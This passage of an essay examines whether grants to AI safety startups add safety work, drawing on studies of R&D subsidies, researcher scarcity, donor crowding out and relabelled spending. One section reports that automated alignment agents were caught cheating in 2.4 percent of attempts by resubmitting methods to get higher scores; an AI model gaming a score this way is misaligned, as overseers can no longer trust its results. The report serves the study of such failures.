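| Lach, average for Israeli firms | $1.23 | $0.74M |
| Bajgar and Srholec, smaller Czech firms | $2.30 | $1.38M |

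By Lach's estimate for small firms, a $1 million grant to a firm with a $2 million budget would produce $7.2 million of safety work. That is implausibly high, which is a good reason not to use the estimate. The other estimates still range from nothing to $1.38 million, so a donor has to decide which of the studied firms a safety startup most resembles.

### Young firms and basic research

Ugur and Trushin (2022), in *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies*, tried to explain why the results vary so much. They used data on 43,650 British firms from 1998 to 2012 and reweighted the unsubsidized firms to resemble the subsidized ones. Subsidies increased R&D in small and young firms, but not in large, old or research-intensive ones. More than 85 percent of the money went to the second group. A programme can therefore show little effect on average even when its grants to young firms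 increase R&D.

Their explanation is that established firms with productive laboratories already do about the most profitable amount of research, so a subsidy can change little. These firms also know far more about their own research than the funder does. A firm that is very good at research can propose a project it would have done anyway, and the funder can't easily tell. A young firm is more likely to be doing less research than would be profitable, for example because it can't raise the money.

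Ugur and Trushin also found that subsidies had a stronger effect on applied research and experimental development than on basic research, where the effect was small or insignificant. The results of basic research are uncertain and rivals can often use them, so a cautious firm may not want to put its own money into such work even when a subsidy makes it cheaper. But Ugur and Trushin cite two studies in which subsidies were more likely to have an effect when firms did basic research, and one in which subsidies crowded out basic research.

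The way governments pay for basic research also affects how much private money goes with it. In 2014, the British agency Innovate UK would pay a small firm up to 100 percent of the cost of fundamental research, but only up to 35 percent for experimental development, according to *Asymmetric information and heterogeneous effects of R&D subsidies* (Ugur and Trushin, 2018). At those rates, a small firm has to add £1.86 of its own for each pound of grant when it starts a new development project, but nothing when it starts a new fundamental research project. The fundamental research grant would show no crowding in of private money, even if nobody would have done the research without it.

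### What this implies for safety startups

Most safety startups are small and young, which makes grants more likely to add to their own spending than to replace it. Ugur and Trushin (2018) found positive effects for startups in particular. But safety startups also tend to spend most of their money on research, and in the British data research-intensive firms responded less to subsidies. Dimos and colleagues likewise found that subsidies worked better in manufacturing but not in high-tech firms. A five-person company building monitors for AI agents is small, young, high-tech and research-intensive, and these studies don't show which of these traits matters most.

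The Czech evidence suggests asking whether the startup is short of money. If small firms respond to grants because they lack finance, a small firm with plenty of willing investors should respond much less. Alice's fundraising shows that model testing already attracts commercial investors. A young competitor with paying customers may raise less than Alice, but it can at least show investors that people buy this kind of product.

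Crowding out in such a company may be hard to notice. Suppose the founders planned to raise $5 million, but receive a $1 million grant and then raise only $4 million. The company does the same work it would have done without the grant, and the founders keep more of the shares. An annual report would accurately list the grant and the safety projects it paid for, but the donor would need to know the original fundraising plan to see that the grant had added nothing. If the grant instead persuades hesitant investors to join, the company may raise more than it planned, as the crowding-in results suggest.

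A startup may want to do research that nobody will buy, such as studying whether an AI system could deceive its overseers years from now, with results that any developer could use. The basic-research findings give little reason to expect the company to add its own money, so a donor shouldn't count on $2.30 of research for each dollar. But if the company would have spent nothing on the project, the grant can't replace any of its spending there. A grant that covers the full cost can then buy a full dollar of additional safety research per dollar, so it can succeed even if the estimated extra private spending is zero.

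Even if a contract restricts the grant to safety work, the donor still has to check whether the company would have done the project anyway. Suppose a startup already planned a $1 million safety evaluation to satisfy a customer. A donor pays half the cost, and the startup uses the $500,000 it saves to make its product faster and more capable. Total research spending rises by the full $500,000 of the grant, so the usual studies would find no crowding out. But the startup does only the safety work it had already planned, and the whole increase goes to capabilities.

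## Which firms a grant changes and whether funders can pick them

Young firms that are short of cash are the most likely to do more research because of a grant, but a funder still has to choose among them. A funder that makes the obvious choice, the applicant with the best team and the most convincing plan, will often pick a firm that would have found the money anyway.

Suppose a funder can support one of two startups, with these invented chances of completing their projects:

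| | Without the grant | With the grant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger applicant | 85% | 90% | 5 points |
| Weaker applicant | 10% | 40% | 30 points |

A funder that wants successful grantees will choose the stronger applicant, which will probably succeed. But the grant would have made six times as much difference to the weaker one, even though that project would still probably have failed. Sabrina Howell, an economist at New York University, writes in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* that a programme supporting only the best projects may pay for things private investors would have funded, while one supporting only poor projects may pay for failures. The funder has to find firms that can succeed only with help.

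### What small grants did for energy startups

The best-known evidence on this comes from *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017), which examines the US Department of Energy's part of SBIR, the federal programme that Wallsten also studied. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), describes the method and results in detail.

The department holds competitions on narrow subjects, such as solar-powered desalination. Outside experts review the applications and an official ranks them. A separate office then decides how many awards to make, and the official doesn't know that number when ranking them. The average competition has about ten applicants and fewer than two winners. Howell obtained the confidential rankings of about 5,700 applications from 1995 to 2013 and compared firms just above the cutoff with firms just below it.

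For winners of a first grant, worth up to $150,000 for about nine months of proof-of-concept work, the chance of raising venture capital afterwards rose from about 10 percent to 19 percent. Howell's main estimates of the increase run from 7 to 14 percentage points, depending on how many firms the comparison includes and how it adjusts for rank. More than half of the effect appeared within a year. Winners also filed almost three times as many patents over the next three years, although that estimate falls to about 1.6 times without adjustments for the firms' earlier record.

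The effect on venture funding was larger for firms that probably had more trouble raising money. It was about 17 points for firms up to two years old and 9 points for older ones. It was 18 points in immature fields such as solar and wind, and 7 points in established ones such as coal and gas. Grants also had a larger effect in years when venture capital was scarce.

The grants did more in cities with a lot of venture capital, which doesn't fit this pattern. Howell calls this a puzzle. Josh Lerner's 1999 study of SBIR also found that winners grew faster than comparable firms only in places with considerable venture investment. Perhaps a grant gets a firm far enough along for investors to consider it, which helps only if there are investors nearby. If so, a small grant could make a big difference to a safety startup in San Francisco, despite the private money around it.

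### Why the larger grants did less

Winners of a first grant could apply for a second one of up to $1 million. Howell found no consistent effect of these larger grants on venture funding, and a smaller effect on patents than the first grants had.

One reason is that many of the most promising firms never applied for the second grant. Of the first-grant winners, 37 percent didn't apply, and 19 percent of those raised venture capital within two years of their first award, compared with 8 or 9 percent of those that applied. Founders told Howell that the paperwork was often not worth the trouble once they had private money. The programme's rules may have discouraged others, because a firm could not change its business strategy or let investors own more than half of it.

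In 2012, the department spent $112 million on 111 larger grants and $38 million on 257 smaller ones. Howell calculates that the $112 million could have paid for about 750 more of the smaller grants.

The second grants also help explain why the first ones worked. A grant could attract investors through *certification*, if they take the award as a sign that experts think highly of the firm, or through *prototyping*, by paying for tests that show them whether the technology works. Oscilla Power, a wave-energy startup in Seattle, won a first grant in May 2011 for modelling and prototype tests. It raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November, and its chief executive credited the test results rather than the prestige of the award.

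Howell's evidence favours prototyping. Once Howell accounted for who won, officials' rankings of the firms did not predict venture funding, patents or revenue, which suggests that officials could not recognize the better firms. Investors therefore had little reason to treat an award as evidence of a firm's quality, and nearly all of the 30 investors Howell interviewed said they did not. Extra cash alone is also an unlikely explanation, because $1 million did not help firms more than $150,000 did. The case for prototyping rests on eliminating other explanations, because the department didn't monitor how firms spent their first grants, and Howell does not rule out certification entirely.

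Santoleri, Mina and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly in *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants*. They studied the European Union's SME Instrument, which gave small and medium-sized firms grants of €0.5 million to €2.5 million for most projects. When the budget ran out, the remaining firms that had scored high enough for a grant instead received a certificate, the Seal of Excellence, meant to help them find money elsewhere. Firms with only the certificate did no better than unsuccessful firms without one. Winning a grant made firms 7 to 12 percentage points more likely to raise private equity, in a sample where 4 percent did so.

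Certification may still matter in other settings. In a separate study of 87 competitions for new ventures, Howell (2017) found that winning a round raised the chance of outside finance by about 35 percent. The effect was largest for ventures that narrowly won and received no cash prize.

Small grants do not always do more than large ones. Santoleri and colleagues found in an earlier version of their study that the SME Instrument's €50,000 grants had no effect on firms, while the large grants had substantial effects. European firms could apply directly for a large grant, so the most promising ones had not already left the programme at an earlier stage.

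Under the prototyping explanation, a grant's effect on a safety startup would depend on what the money lets it demonstrate. A company that builds monitors for AI agents can use $150,000 to show customers and investors that its monitor catches misbehaviour. A company that studies how to control much more capable future systems may do excellent work with the same money and still have nothing an investor wants to buy. The first grant could lead to much more spending than the second, but it wouldn't necessarily do more for safety.

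### How investors' money can outweigh the grant

Howell recorded whether firms received venture capital, but not how much. If a typical round brings in $10 million, raising the chance of one by 9 percentage points adds an expected $0.9 million to what the firm can spend, six times the $150,000 grant.

If a donor makes 100 such grants for $15 million, then by Howell's estimate 19 of the firms raise venture capital, but ten would have done so anyway. The other nine raise an additional $90 million, and the donor can't tell which of the 19 they are. Most of the donor's effect on the field then depends on how these nine firms spend that $90 million.

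The size of the round is an assumption, and the result changes in proportion to it:

| Venture round | Expected extra money per grant | Per dollar of grant |
|---|---|---|
| $1.6M, as at Oscilla | $0.14M | $0.96 |
| $5M | $0.45M | $3 |
| $10M | $0.90M | $6 |
| $20M | $1.80M | $12 |

The return appears to be much lower in Europe. Santoleri and colleagues roughly estimate that an average grant of €1.6 million led to about €124,000 of extra private equity, or 8 cents per euro. They followed firms for only a few years, so the full amount may be higher. The grants they studied were also ten times as large as those in Howell's study, and the firms rarely raised equity. A six-to-one return is therefore plausible only for a small grant to a startup that could realistically attract a large funding round.

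Some of the investment that grant winners attract may also come at the expense of other startups. Howell found no sign that winners took investment from losing applicants in the same city, but could not test whether they took it from firms that had never applied. If an investor has already decided to put $10 million into AI security, a grant may only determine which company gets it. The donor's effect is then the difference between what that company does with the money and what the other company would have done with it.

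Suppose, however, that the $0.9 million is new money and that the firm spends the whole $150,000 grant on safety work it would not otherwise have done. The total effect still depends heavily on the mix of work the investors' money pays for:

| How the firm spends the venture money | Safety work added | Capabilities work added |
|---|---|---|
| 60% safety, 20% capabilities | $0.69M | $0.18M |
| 30% safety, 50% capabilities | $0.42M | $0.45M |
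| 10% safety, 70% capabilities | $0.24M | $0.63M |

All three firms could truthfully report spending every dollar of the grant on safety. If a dollar of capabilities work does as much harm as a dollar of safety work does good, the first grant does $510,000 of net good, the second does slightly more harm than good, and the third does $390,000 of net harm. The grant itself accounts for only a seventh of the expected extra spending, so a donor who examines a startup's grant budget line by line but never asks what it would do with a $10 million round overlooks most of that spending.

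This also means a safety donor can't count later venture funding as a success without knowing what the investors are paying for. Ordinary innovation policy does count it as a success, and Howell uses it as an early sign that a firm is doing well.

### Who applies and who keeps winning

A funder can choose only among the firms that apply, and applying takes time. Founders and investors told Howell that an SBIR application could take one or two employees two months of full-time work. Takalo, Tanayama and Toivanen account for this effort in their model of Finnish R&D subsidies, in which a firm applies only if it expects the subsidy to be worth more than the effort. A firm whose plans a grant would barely change may therefore apply because the paperwork is easy for it, while a two-person startup that badly needs the money may not find the time.

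Some firms become very good at applying for grants. In the Energy Department's programme, 71 percent of firms applied only once, but seven firms submitted more than 50 applications each. Critics call companies that depend on such awards "SBIR mills". In a report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, Howell (2019) found that each earlier award reduced a new award's effect on patents by 20 percent, with patents weighted by how often later patents cited them. Lerner also found that additional awards had diminishing returns.

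Officials nevertheless tended to favour experienced winners. In Howell's data, the number of awards a firm had won from other agencies was the strongest predictor of a high rank. A new grant was likely to change these experienced firms least. Officials may have had good reasons to favour them, since a firm with 20 completed projects is a safe choice, but such a firm may not need the money.

*The Behavioral Additionality of Government Research Grants* (2024) estimates that grants from an Austrian programme raised firms' chance of filing a European patent application by around 12 percentage points, with stronger effects among older and more experienced firms. Some such programmes try to get firms to attempt harder projects than they otherwise would. An established company may be able to do that when a new one can't, so a safety funder might get more than it expects from an experienced testing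 company if the grant pays for work the company has been avoiding.

Repeated grants also mean something different when no one will buy the research. A safety startup that studies deception in future AI systems might need a new grant every year because it has no customers. It would look like an SBIR mill in the data, even though each grant could be paying for work that would otherwise stop. Patents and venture funding are poor measures of such a company, so the funder would have to examine the research itself.

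### Open calls and narrow ones

Funders also influence who applies by what they ask for. The US Air Force used to run its SBIR competitions on specific topics, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of competition using firms on either side of each award cutoff. Its main sample had 2,283 firms that had never won an SBIR award before.

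Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of later getting an ordinary defence contract by about 11 percentage points, of getting venture investment by 12 points and of getting a patent by 9 points. Awards on a specified topic were worth about $150,000, compared with about $50,000 for open awards, but winning one had no positive effect on any of these outcomes. It did appear to make a firm more likely to win further SBIR awards, although that estimate is only weakly significant.

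Open competitions attracted younger firms with fewer earlier defence contracts, so the difference might have come entirely from who applied. To test this, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 firms that had applied to specified-topic competitions before applying to an open one. Winning an open award still increased these firms' defence contracts and their output of more original patents. The effect on venture funding was also positive, but it was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the firms' age, size and technology. The Air Force's open format therefore seems to have mattered, as well as the mix of applicants, except perhaps for venture funding.

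AI safety funders also choose between open calls and requests for specific products. Coefficient Giving's list of 21 research areas is narrower than an open call but much broader than a request for a specific product. An open call could bring in ideas that the funder's staff haven't thought of, from founders who don't follow the safety literature.

But the Air Force had advantages that a safety donor lacks. It was a potential customer with an enormous budget, and a startup that won an open award could show investors that the military was interested. The Air Force also encouraged firms to adapt products they were already developing for private markets, since technology with both military and commercial uses was a good result for it. If a safety donor does the same, it may attract companies that describe an existing AI product as a safety tool, and the donor would then help finance that product's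 commercial development. Donors that use open calls therefore have more reason to check what each firm was already building.

### How well funders can judge safety proposals

In Howell's study of Energy Department grants, officials' rankings did not predict which applicants would succeed, which suggests that experts may be unable to pick the winners from several reasonable proposals. In her study of venture competitions, however, judges' rankings strongly predicted how ventures would do. The results may differ because the Energy Department's officials were judging early technologies in narrow fields, and their applicants may also have been more alike. Neither study shows how well experts can judge AI safety research, where success is harder to define than whether a company raises money or stays in business.

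*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) offers some evidence on whether AI models can judge safety research. Models chose between the proposals in each of 92 pairs, and the best model matched the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans and 50 percent for guessing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang reports a November 2026 rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. So a funder can't yet hand this judgement to a model, even though models have become much better at doing research.

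The human figure shows that experts share some idea of what a good proposal looks like, but they would still disagree with the label on almost one pair in four. Experts could also agree perfectly and still fund the wrong projects if they share a mistaken view of which research will matter in five years.

A funder who judges quality accurately can still favour firms that need the grant less. In the invented example at the start of this section, a funder who picks the stronger applicant 77 percent of the time raises the chance of a completed project by about 11 percentage points on average, while choosing by coin toss would raise it by 17.5 points. The example is extreme, and it treats the two projects as equally valuable. If the stronger project would do ten times as much for safety, it would be the right choice even though the grant changes its chances only a little. A funder therefore has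 to judge both how valuable the work is and how likely it is to happen without the grant, and being good at the first judgement doesn't guarantee being good at the second.

Quality and access to money may also be less closely linked in safety research than in energy technology. If an excellent proposal addresses a problem without customers, the most likely alternative to one donor's grant is a grant from another donor. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund would support a promising startup that Coefficient turned down, a Coefficient grant would not add that startup's work. It would free the other fund's money for its next-best applicant, which may be nearly as good or much worse.

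Donors could subsidize investors instead of choosing firms themselves. Many governments do this with tax credits for angel investors, individuals who put their own money into young companies. Howell and four co-authors found that American credits raised the number of angel investments by about 18 percent but did not appear to create more high-tech firms or jobs. Some of the credits went to company insiders and founders' relatives who would have invested anyway. The extra money also tended to reach firms with little growth, while professional investors seeking a huge success responded less to the credit. Subsidizing investors therefore doesn't solve the problem of picking firms that the money would change, and investors have no particular reason to prefer the startup that does more for safety.

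### Asking for research that would not otherwise happen

A funder can require that the work would not happen without the grant. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models and supports research on their risks, did so when it opened its Challenge Fund in March 2025. According to its *Grants* page, proposals should offer research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". The fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project and invites applicants from universities and nonprofits, not companies. A donor to startups could use the same rule but would have the same difficulty enforcing it.

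Every applicant has a reason to say that the project depends on the grant, and many will believe it. The Institute's researchers work with shortlisted applicants on their proposals, and the Institute pays monthly in arrears after progress reports. These steps can show whether a project is well designed and whether the work took place, but not what the applicant would have done without the grant. Paying in arrears may even favour applicants who can cover the first month's costs themselves, although the Institute may make one advance payment in exceptional cases.

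A donor can still look for evidence of whether a startup would have done the work without the grant. Plans and budgets from before the startup heard about the grant may show whether it already intended to do the work. Written rejections from investors are more informative if the investors thought the research would take too long to pay off than if they thought the team was weak. A signed customer contract that requires the safety evaluation the grant would fund is strong evidence that the startup would have done it anyway. This evidence isn't conclusive, because founders and investors can change their minds, but it is better than a statement on an application form.

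Funders could learn more about whether their grantees needed the money by following the applicants they reject. If half of the rejected projects go ahead within two years, as about half of the comparable unfunded startups did in Lazio, the funder has reason to doubt that all of its grantees needed a grant. Rejected applicants are usually weaker, so their success rate probably understates what the grantees could have done alone. A funder could make the comparison fairer by drawing lots among proposals close to the cutoff. It would lose little if its rankings near the cutoff are as uninformative as the Energy Department's were.

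The main obstacle to measuring what grants change is the small number of applicants. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 19 percent in the share of firms that raise venture capital, a funder would need roughly 240 firms with grants and 240 without. The AI Safety Fund's latest 11 recipients are far too few, and many of them are not startups. Several funders would have to pool their records for years to measure even this effect, and for longer to learn whether the firms did more safety work.

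## Whether funded startups take researchers and donations from other safety work

A startup can spend a whole grant on safety work it would not otherwise have done and still add little to the field. For example, if it hires three researchers away from a safety nonprofit, the nonprofit does less safety work. Donations can shift similarly when one funder's grant leads another to give less. These losses are part of L in the full account above. Most studies of crowding out miss these losses because they measure only the funded firm's spending.

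### What happens when researchers are scarce

Most R&D spending goes on salaries. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that this makes subsidies less effective than they look, because higher pay only slightly increases the number of scientists. When a government funds more research, employers compete for much the same people, and part of the money goes to raising their pay. Using American wage data, Goolsbee found that government R&D spending significantly raised scientists' pay, particularly in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Mining and civil engineers, who had little to do with defence, got no such rise, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article that discusses the research.

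The size of the effect depends on the *elasticity of supply*, the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when pay rises by 1 percent. Suppose a field has 1,000 safety researchers who each earn $200,000. Funded startups arrive with another $20 million for salaries, while the other employers' salary budgets stay at $200 million. At the old rate of pay, the startups could hire 100 people. But competition for staff raises everyone's pay:

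| Elasticity of supply | New pay | Startups hire | Other employers lose | Researchers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $220,000 | 91 | 91 | 0 |
| 0.5 | $213,100 | 94 | 62 | 32 |
| 2 | $206,500 | 97 | 31 | 66 |
| Unlimited | $200,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the startups can accurately tell their donors that they hired 94 people, but the field has grown by only 32. A small grant has the same problem because it raises every salary in the field, though by too little for anyone to notice. If the elasticity is *e*, a fraction *e*/(1 + *e*) of the extra salary spending from a small grant pays for additional research, or one-third when *e* is 0.5. The first invented firm added $230,000 of safety work, but if all of that went on salaries, the field would gain only about $77,000 of additional work.

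Goolsbee concludes that the usual estimates of the effects of R&D policy may be 30 to 50 percent too high. With that correction, the average of $1.075 in extra R&D spending per dollar of subsidy would buy only 72 to 83 cents of additional research. The correction could be smaller for AI safety, which can draw people from the much larger fields of machine learning and cybersecurity, but larger for experienced safety researchers, who take years to train.

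In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, Romer (2001) criticized American policymakers for subsidizing companies' demand for scientists without considering whether universities could supply them. A safety donor has a similar choice between funding startups, which raises demand for researchers, and funding training, which raises the supply.

### Where startups find their staff

By rough public estimates, about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. The number of technical researchers among them rose from about 300 to 600, which implies growth of about 26 percent a year, although the later count also included more organizations. Philanthropic funding, by contrast, is on course to triple in one year. Some of the extra money will buy computing power, but unless the workforce grows much faster than before, some will probably go to higher pay.

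AI developers employ many people outside their safety teams who could do safety work. Olson's rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), as reported in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, is that about 373 of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work on safety, or 3.4 percent. Mentat warns that the count has no clear definition of safety work. A startup that recruits from the other 96.6 percent adds a safety researcher and may slow a developer down slightly. But it has to compete with enormous pay and vast computing resources, as Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes them, and a company relying on a $150,000 grant can't match those.

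Startups can hire more affordably from fellowships, which train people for safety careers, usually over a few months and with a mentor. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* looked at 647 people who had taken part in nine of these programmes and found that about 80 percent still worked in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. The author calls the results directional because they rely on quick, subjective judgements and cover only people who listed the fellowship on LinkedIn. In a reply to a reader, the author estimated that another 4.5 percent worked at frontier developers outside the safety teams. If these figures are roughly right, a startup that hires a former fellow is usually hiring someone who would have worked on safety anyway.

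Many founders come from the same programmes. MATS, one of the largest, reports that about 10 percent of its 446 fellows have co-founded AI safety startups, including Apollo Research. Coefficient Giving, SFF and Longview Philanthropy fund MATS, so philanthropists may have paid for a founder's training before anyone gives the company a grant.

BlueDot's case for startups depends on startups adding people to the field, but its own incubator recruits partly from people already in it. BlueDot's *Incubator Week* offers up to $200,000 in grants and is aimed at people "working in or adjacent to AI safety" or other catastrophic-risk fields who are ready to leave their current work. BlueDot advises applicants that they give up relatively little by leaving a job someone else could easily take over. However, its *Announcing Incubator Week v2* names BlueDot's introductory courses as the main route into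 the programme, and those courses can bring in newcomers.

The advice about replaceable jobs is sound, because a nonprofit that loses someone doesn't lose all of that person's work if it can hire a good replacement. Replacing junior staff should be fairly easy. Fellowships were expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice as many as worked in the field a year earlier, and few employers are looking for them. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) found 69 advertised jobs at eight safety organizations on 17 June. Only 6 percent were open to people early in their careers, while 46 percent had a senior title. The sample is small, and organizations fill many senior jobs without advertising them.

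Senior researchers are much harder to replace than junior ones. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organizations lacked experienced people to supervise juniors, even when they had the money to hire. A nonprofit that loses a senior researcher may therefore also have to take on fewer juniors. The field may lose little if that researcher founds a startup and trains juniors there, but it loses both the research and the supervision if the new founder spends most of the week on sales and fundraising.

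*AI safety undervalues founders* argues instead that many promising research agendas could absorb more people, so the field needs founders to build organizations around them. The MATS Research interviews give this some support, since a few large organizations could have supervised more staff but had internal limits on hiring. A founder who left one of these organizations could create jobs that would not otherwise exist.

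BlueDot's assumption is therefore most plausible for a startup that trains newcomers or hires engineers from outside safety, under a founder who can manage them, and least plausible for one built around a nonprofit's best researchers. A donor can ask where the first few employees worked before, who has replaced them there, and how much time the founder will have for research.

### Whether other donors give less

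The closest evidence on how other funders respond to a grant comes from charities. In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) studied the tax returns of 8,062 American charities, most of them in human services. Events such as hurricanes can raise both government grants and private gifts, so the researchers used statistical methods meant to isolate changes in grants that were not caused by such events. They found that a $1,000 government grant reduced private donations by $727.

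Donations fell after a grant because the charity cut its fundraising. For a $1,000 grant, it spent $137 less on fundraising, which reduced donations by $772. With fundraising held constant, donors gave $45 more. Counting the money it saved on fundraising, the charity was only $410 better off. Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, explains that many charities set a target for the year and more or less stop raising money once they reach it, even when further fundraising would pay for itself.

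A startup founder might also spend less time fundraising after winning a grant and go back to building the product. But founders who want to grow quickly have less reason to stop at a fixed target, and investors will push them to keep raising money. Andreoni and Payne suggest requiring charities to match part of a grant with new donations, which is feasible if donations fall because charities fundraise less rather than because donors are reluctant to give. A safety donor could similarly require a startup that accepts a grant to keep trying to raise the amount it had planned.

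Results from other countries vary. In Canada, overall crowding out was close to 100 percent, although individuals who gave directly did not give less. Andreoni and Payne's *Crowding Out Charitable Contributions in Canada* traces part of the loss to other charities, which cut their giving to organizations that had received grants. This could easily happen in AI safety too, because its few large foundations often consider the same applicants.

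Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith found the opposite in Britain. They studied more than 5,000 applications for National Lottery grants, including cases where one charity won and another with a similar or better score did not. Grants did not fully replace other income, and charities with incomes below £1 million a year showed the strongest signs of attracting more of it. The effect lasted well beyond the year of the award. Applicants usually wanted money for a distinct new activity, and Andreoni thinks a grant can act as seed money or as a sign of quality. Safety startups are also small, and many ask for money to start something new.

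If a safety foundation gives a startup less because another funder has given it a grant, the foundation can fund its next-best applicant instead, so the field doesn't necessarily lose the money. An individual donor or commercial investor who does the same may spend the money on something unrelated. But if the startup's grant comes from a fixed safety budget, less is left for other projects even if no other donor changes how much they give.

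Grantmakers' time is also scarce. An estimated 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, and funders have passed over promising projects for lack of staff to assess them. If investigating a startup's finances and ownership takes as long as assessing three nonprofits, reviewing the startup may delay the nonprofits' grants even when there is enough money for all four.

### Whether AI agents make researchers less scarce

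All of this assumes that people do the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of it. They asked agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with harmful requests. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one on a model for about 30 minutes. A separate system scored the results and rejected any method that made the model significantly less capable.

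Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed solutions to seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting new agents from a human idea did not improve their results. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for humans to refine.

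An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips used to train the models, which is less than the $1,200 for one researcher working for eight hours. A safety startup can also buy far more agent time without noticeably raising its price, so the supply for this kind of work is highly elastic and the startup doesn't have to take anyone from a nonprofit.

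Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, expected that organizations could spend $10 million to $100 million on compute for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027. At $4 an hour, $10 million would buy 2.5 million hours of agent time, about twice the hours 600 people work in a year. He said the work still needed too much human intervention for organizations to spend that much on it, but that automated pipelines could already scale much further than a year earlier.

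If compute becomes the main limit, access to capital will matter more, which strengthens the argument for companies. The upper end of Hobbhahn's range is more than SFF expects to give to all its grantees in 2026, but less than Alice raised in one round. Hobbhahn also thinks venture investors move faster than philanthropists. However, he heads a company that stands to benefit from this argument. Large foundations could also pay for compute.

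Agents don't remove the need for senior researchers. Chen and colleagues chose problems that existing benchmarks can measure, but still caught agents cheating in 2.4 percent of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method for another chance at a higher score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research has no such clear test, so automated work could contain serious errors that neither humans nor agents notice. MATS Research's interviewees reported that experienced engineers use AI tools far better than junior ones, who often accept poor code. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. A startup with many agents may therefore need fewer juniors but compete even harder for people who can check the results.

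Some of the problems in the experiment are the kind of frequent fault that Trout argues developers already compete to fix. Two of the three researchers behind it are affiliated with Anthropic. Buying compute for a startup to work on the same problems would take few researchers from other safety organizations, but the donor might be paying for work that a developer would have done anyway.

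## Whether work labelled as safety is safety work

A donor who pays for safety work gives startups a reason to do more of it, but also a reason to describe more of their existing work as safety, which costs much less. *Relabelling* means reporting existing or unrelated work under the heading that attracts the subsidy, and it doesn't require lying. Suppose a startup employs an engineer to stop its chatbot from quoting wrong prices. Before the grant, the startup lists the engineer under product development in its accounts. Afterwards, it lists the engineer under AI reliability, which the grant agreement counts as safety. Both descriptions are accurate, but the engineer's work hasn't changed.

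### Relabelled research in China

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) measured the relabelling of other spending as R&D under InnoCom, a programme that cuts a firm's corporate tax rate to 15 percent if the firm spends a large enough share of its sales on R&D. After a 2008 reform, the ordinary rate was 25 percent, and the required share was 6 percent for small firms, 4 percent for medium ones and 3 percent for large ones.

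A medium firm with sales of 100 million yuan, a taxable profit of 10 million and an R&D budget of 3 million might need another 1 million of R&D spending to qualify for a tax saving of 1 million. The saving would roughly cover the cost of doing the extra research, but the firm would keep the whole saving if it moved 1 million of office expenses into the R&D account instead.

Tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year show that firms cluster just above the threshold for their size. Chen and colleagues used firms further from the thresholds to estimate the pattern without the tax cut. They estimate that, among firms near the thresholds in 2011, the programme raised reported R&D by 25 percent for large firms, 17 percent for medium ones and 10 percent for small ones.

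Chinese accounting rules count R&D as an administrative expense, along with items such as business travel and office equipment. If firms were relabelling these other expenses as R&D, the other expenses should drop where reported R&D reaches the threshold, and they did. In large firms the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the R&D needed to qualify. There was no such drop at the thresholds for firms of other sizes. Chen and colleagues then fitted a model in which firms choose between real research and relabelling, and estimated that 24.2 percent of reported R&D was relabelled. They acknowledge that some of the drop could have a legitimate reason, such as firms actually moving money from administration to research, or counting research they had previously overlooked.

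The invented firm from earlier did $1.20 million of safety work without a grant and $1.43 million with one. If the second figure were only what the firm reported, and 24.2 percent of it were other work relabelled as safety, the real amount would be $1.08 million. The grant would then have reduced safety work by about $120,000. A safety startup may relabel much less than Chinese manufacturers did, but relabelling 16 percent of the reported figure would erase the gain.

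### Why AI safety is harder to audit

The Chinese authorities had some advantages over a safety donor. They could check invoices, they audited the firms that applied, and they could easily tell the purchase of an office desk from research. In AI, the same piece of work is often both a safety measure and a product improvement. Reducing a system's false statements can prevent harm, and customers also want it. A system that follows instructions well is less likely to do something its user didn't intend, but it is also more useful, including to a user who wants help with a crime.

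Whether work counts as safety work depends, under the definition used here, on its main effect. A startup's accounts don't record that effect, so an auditor could confirm every hour on its timesheets and still not know how much safety work it had done.

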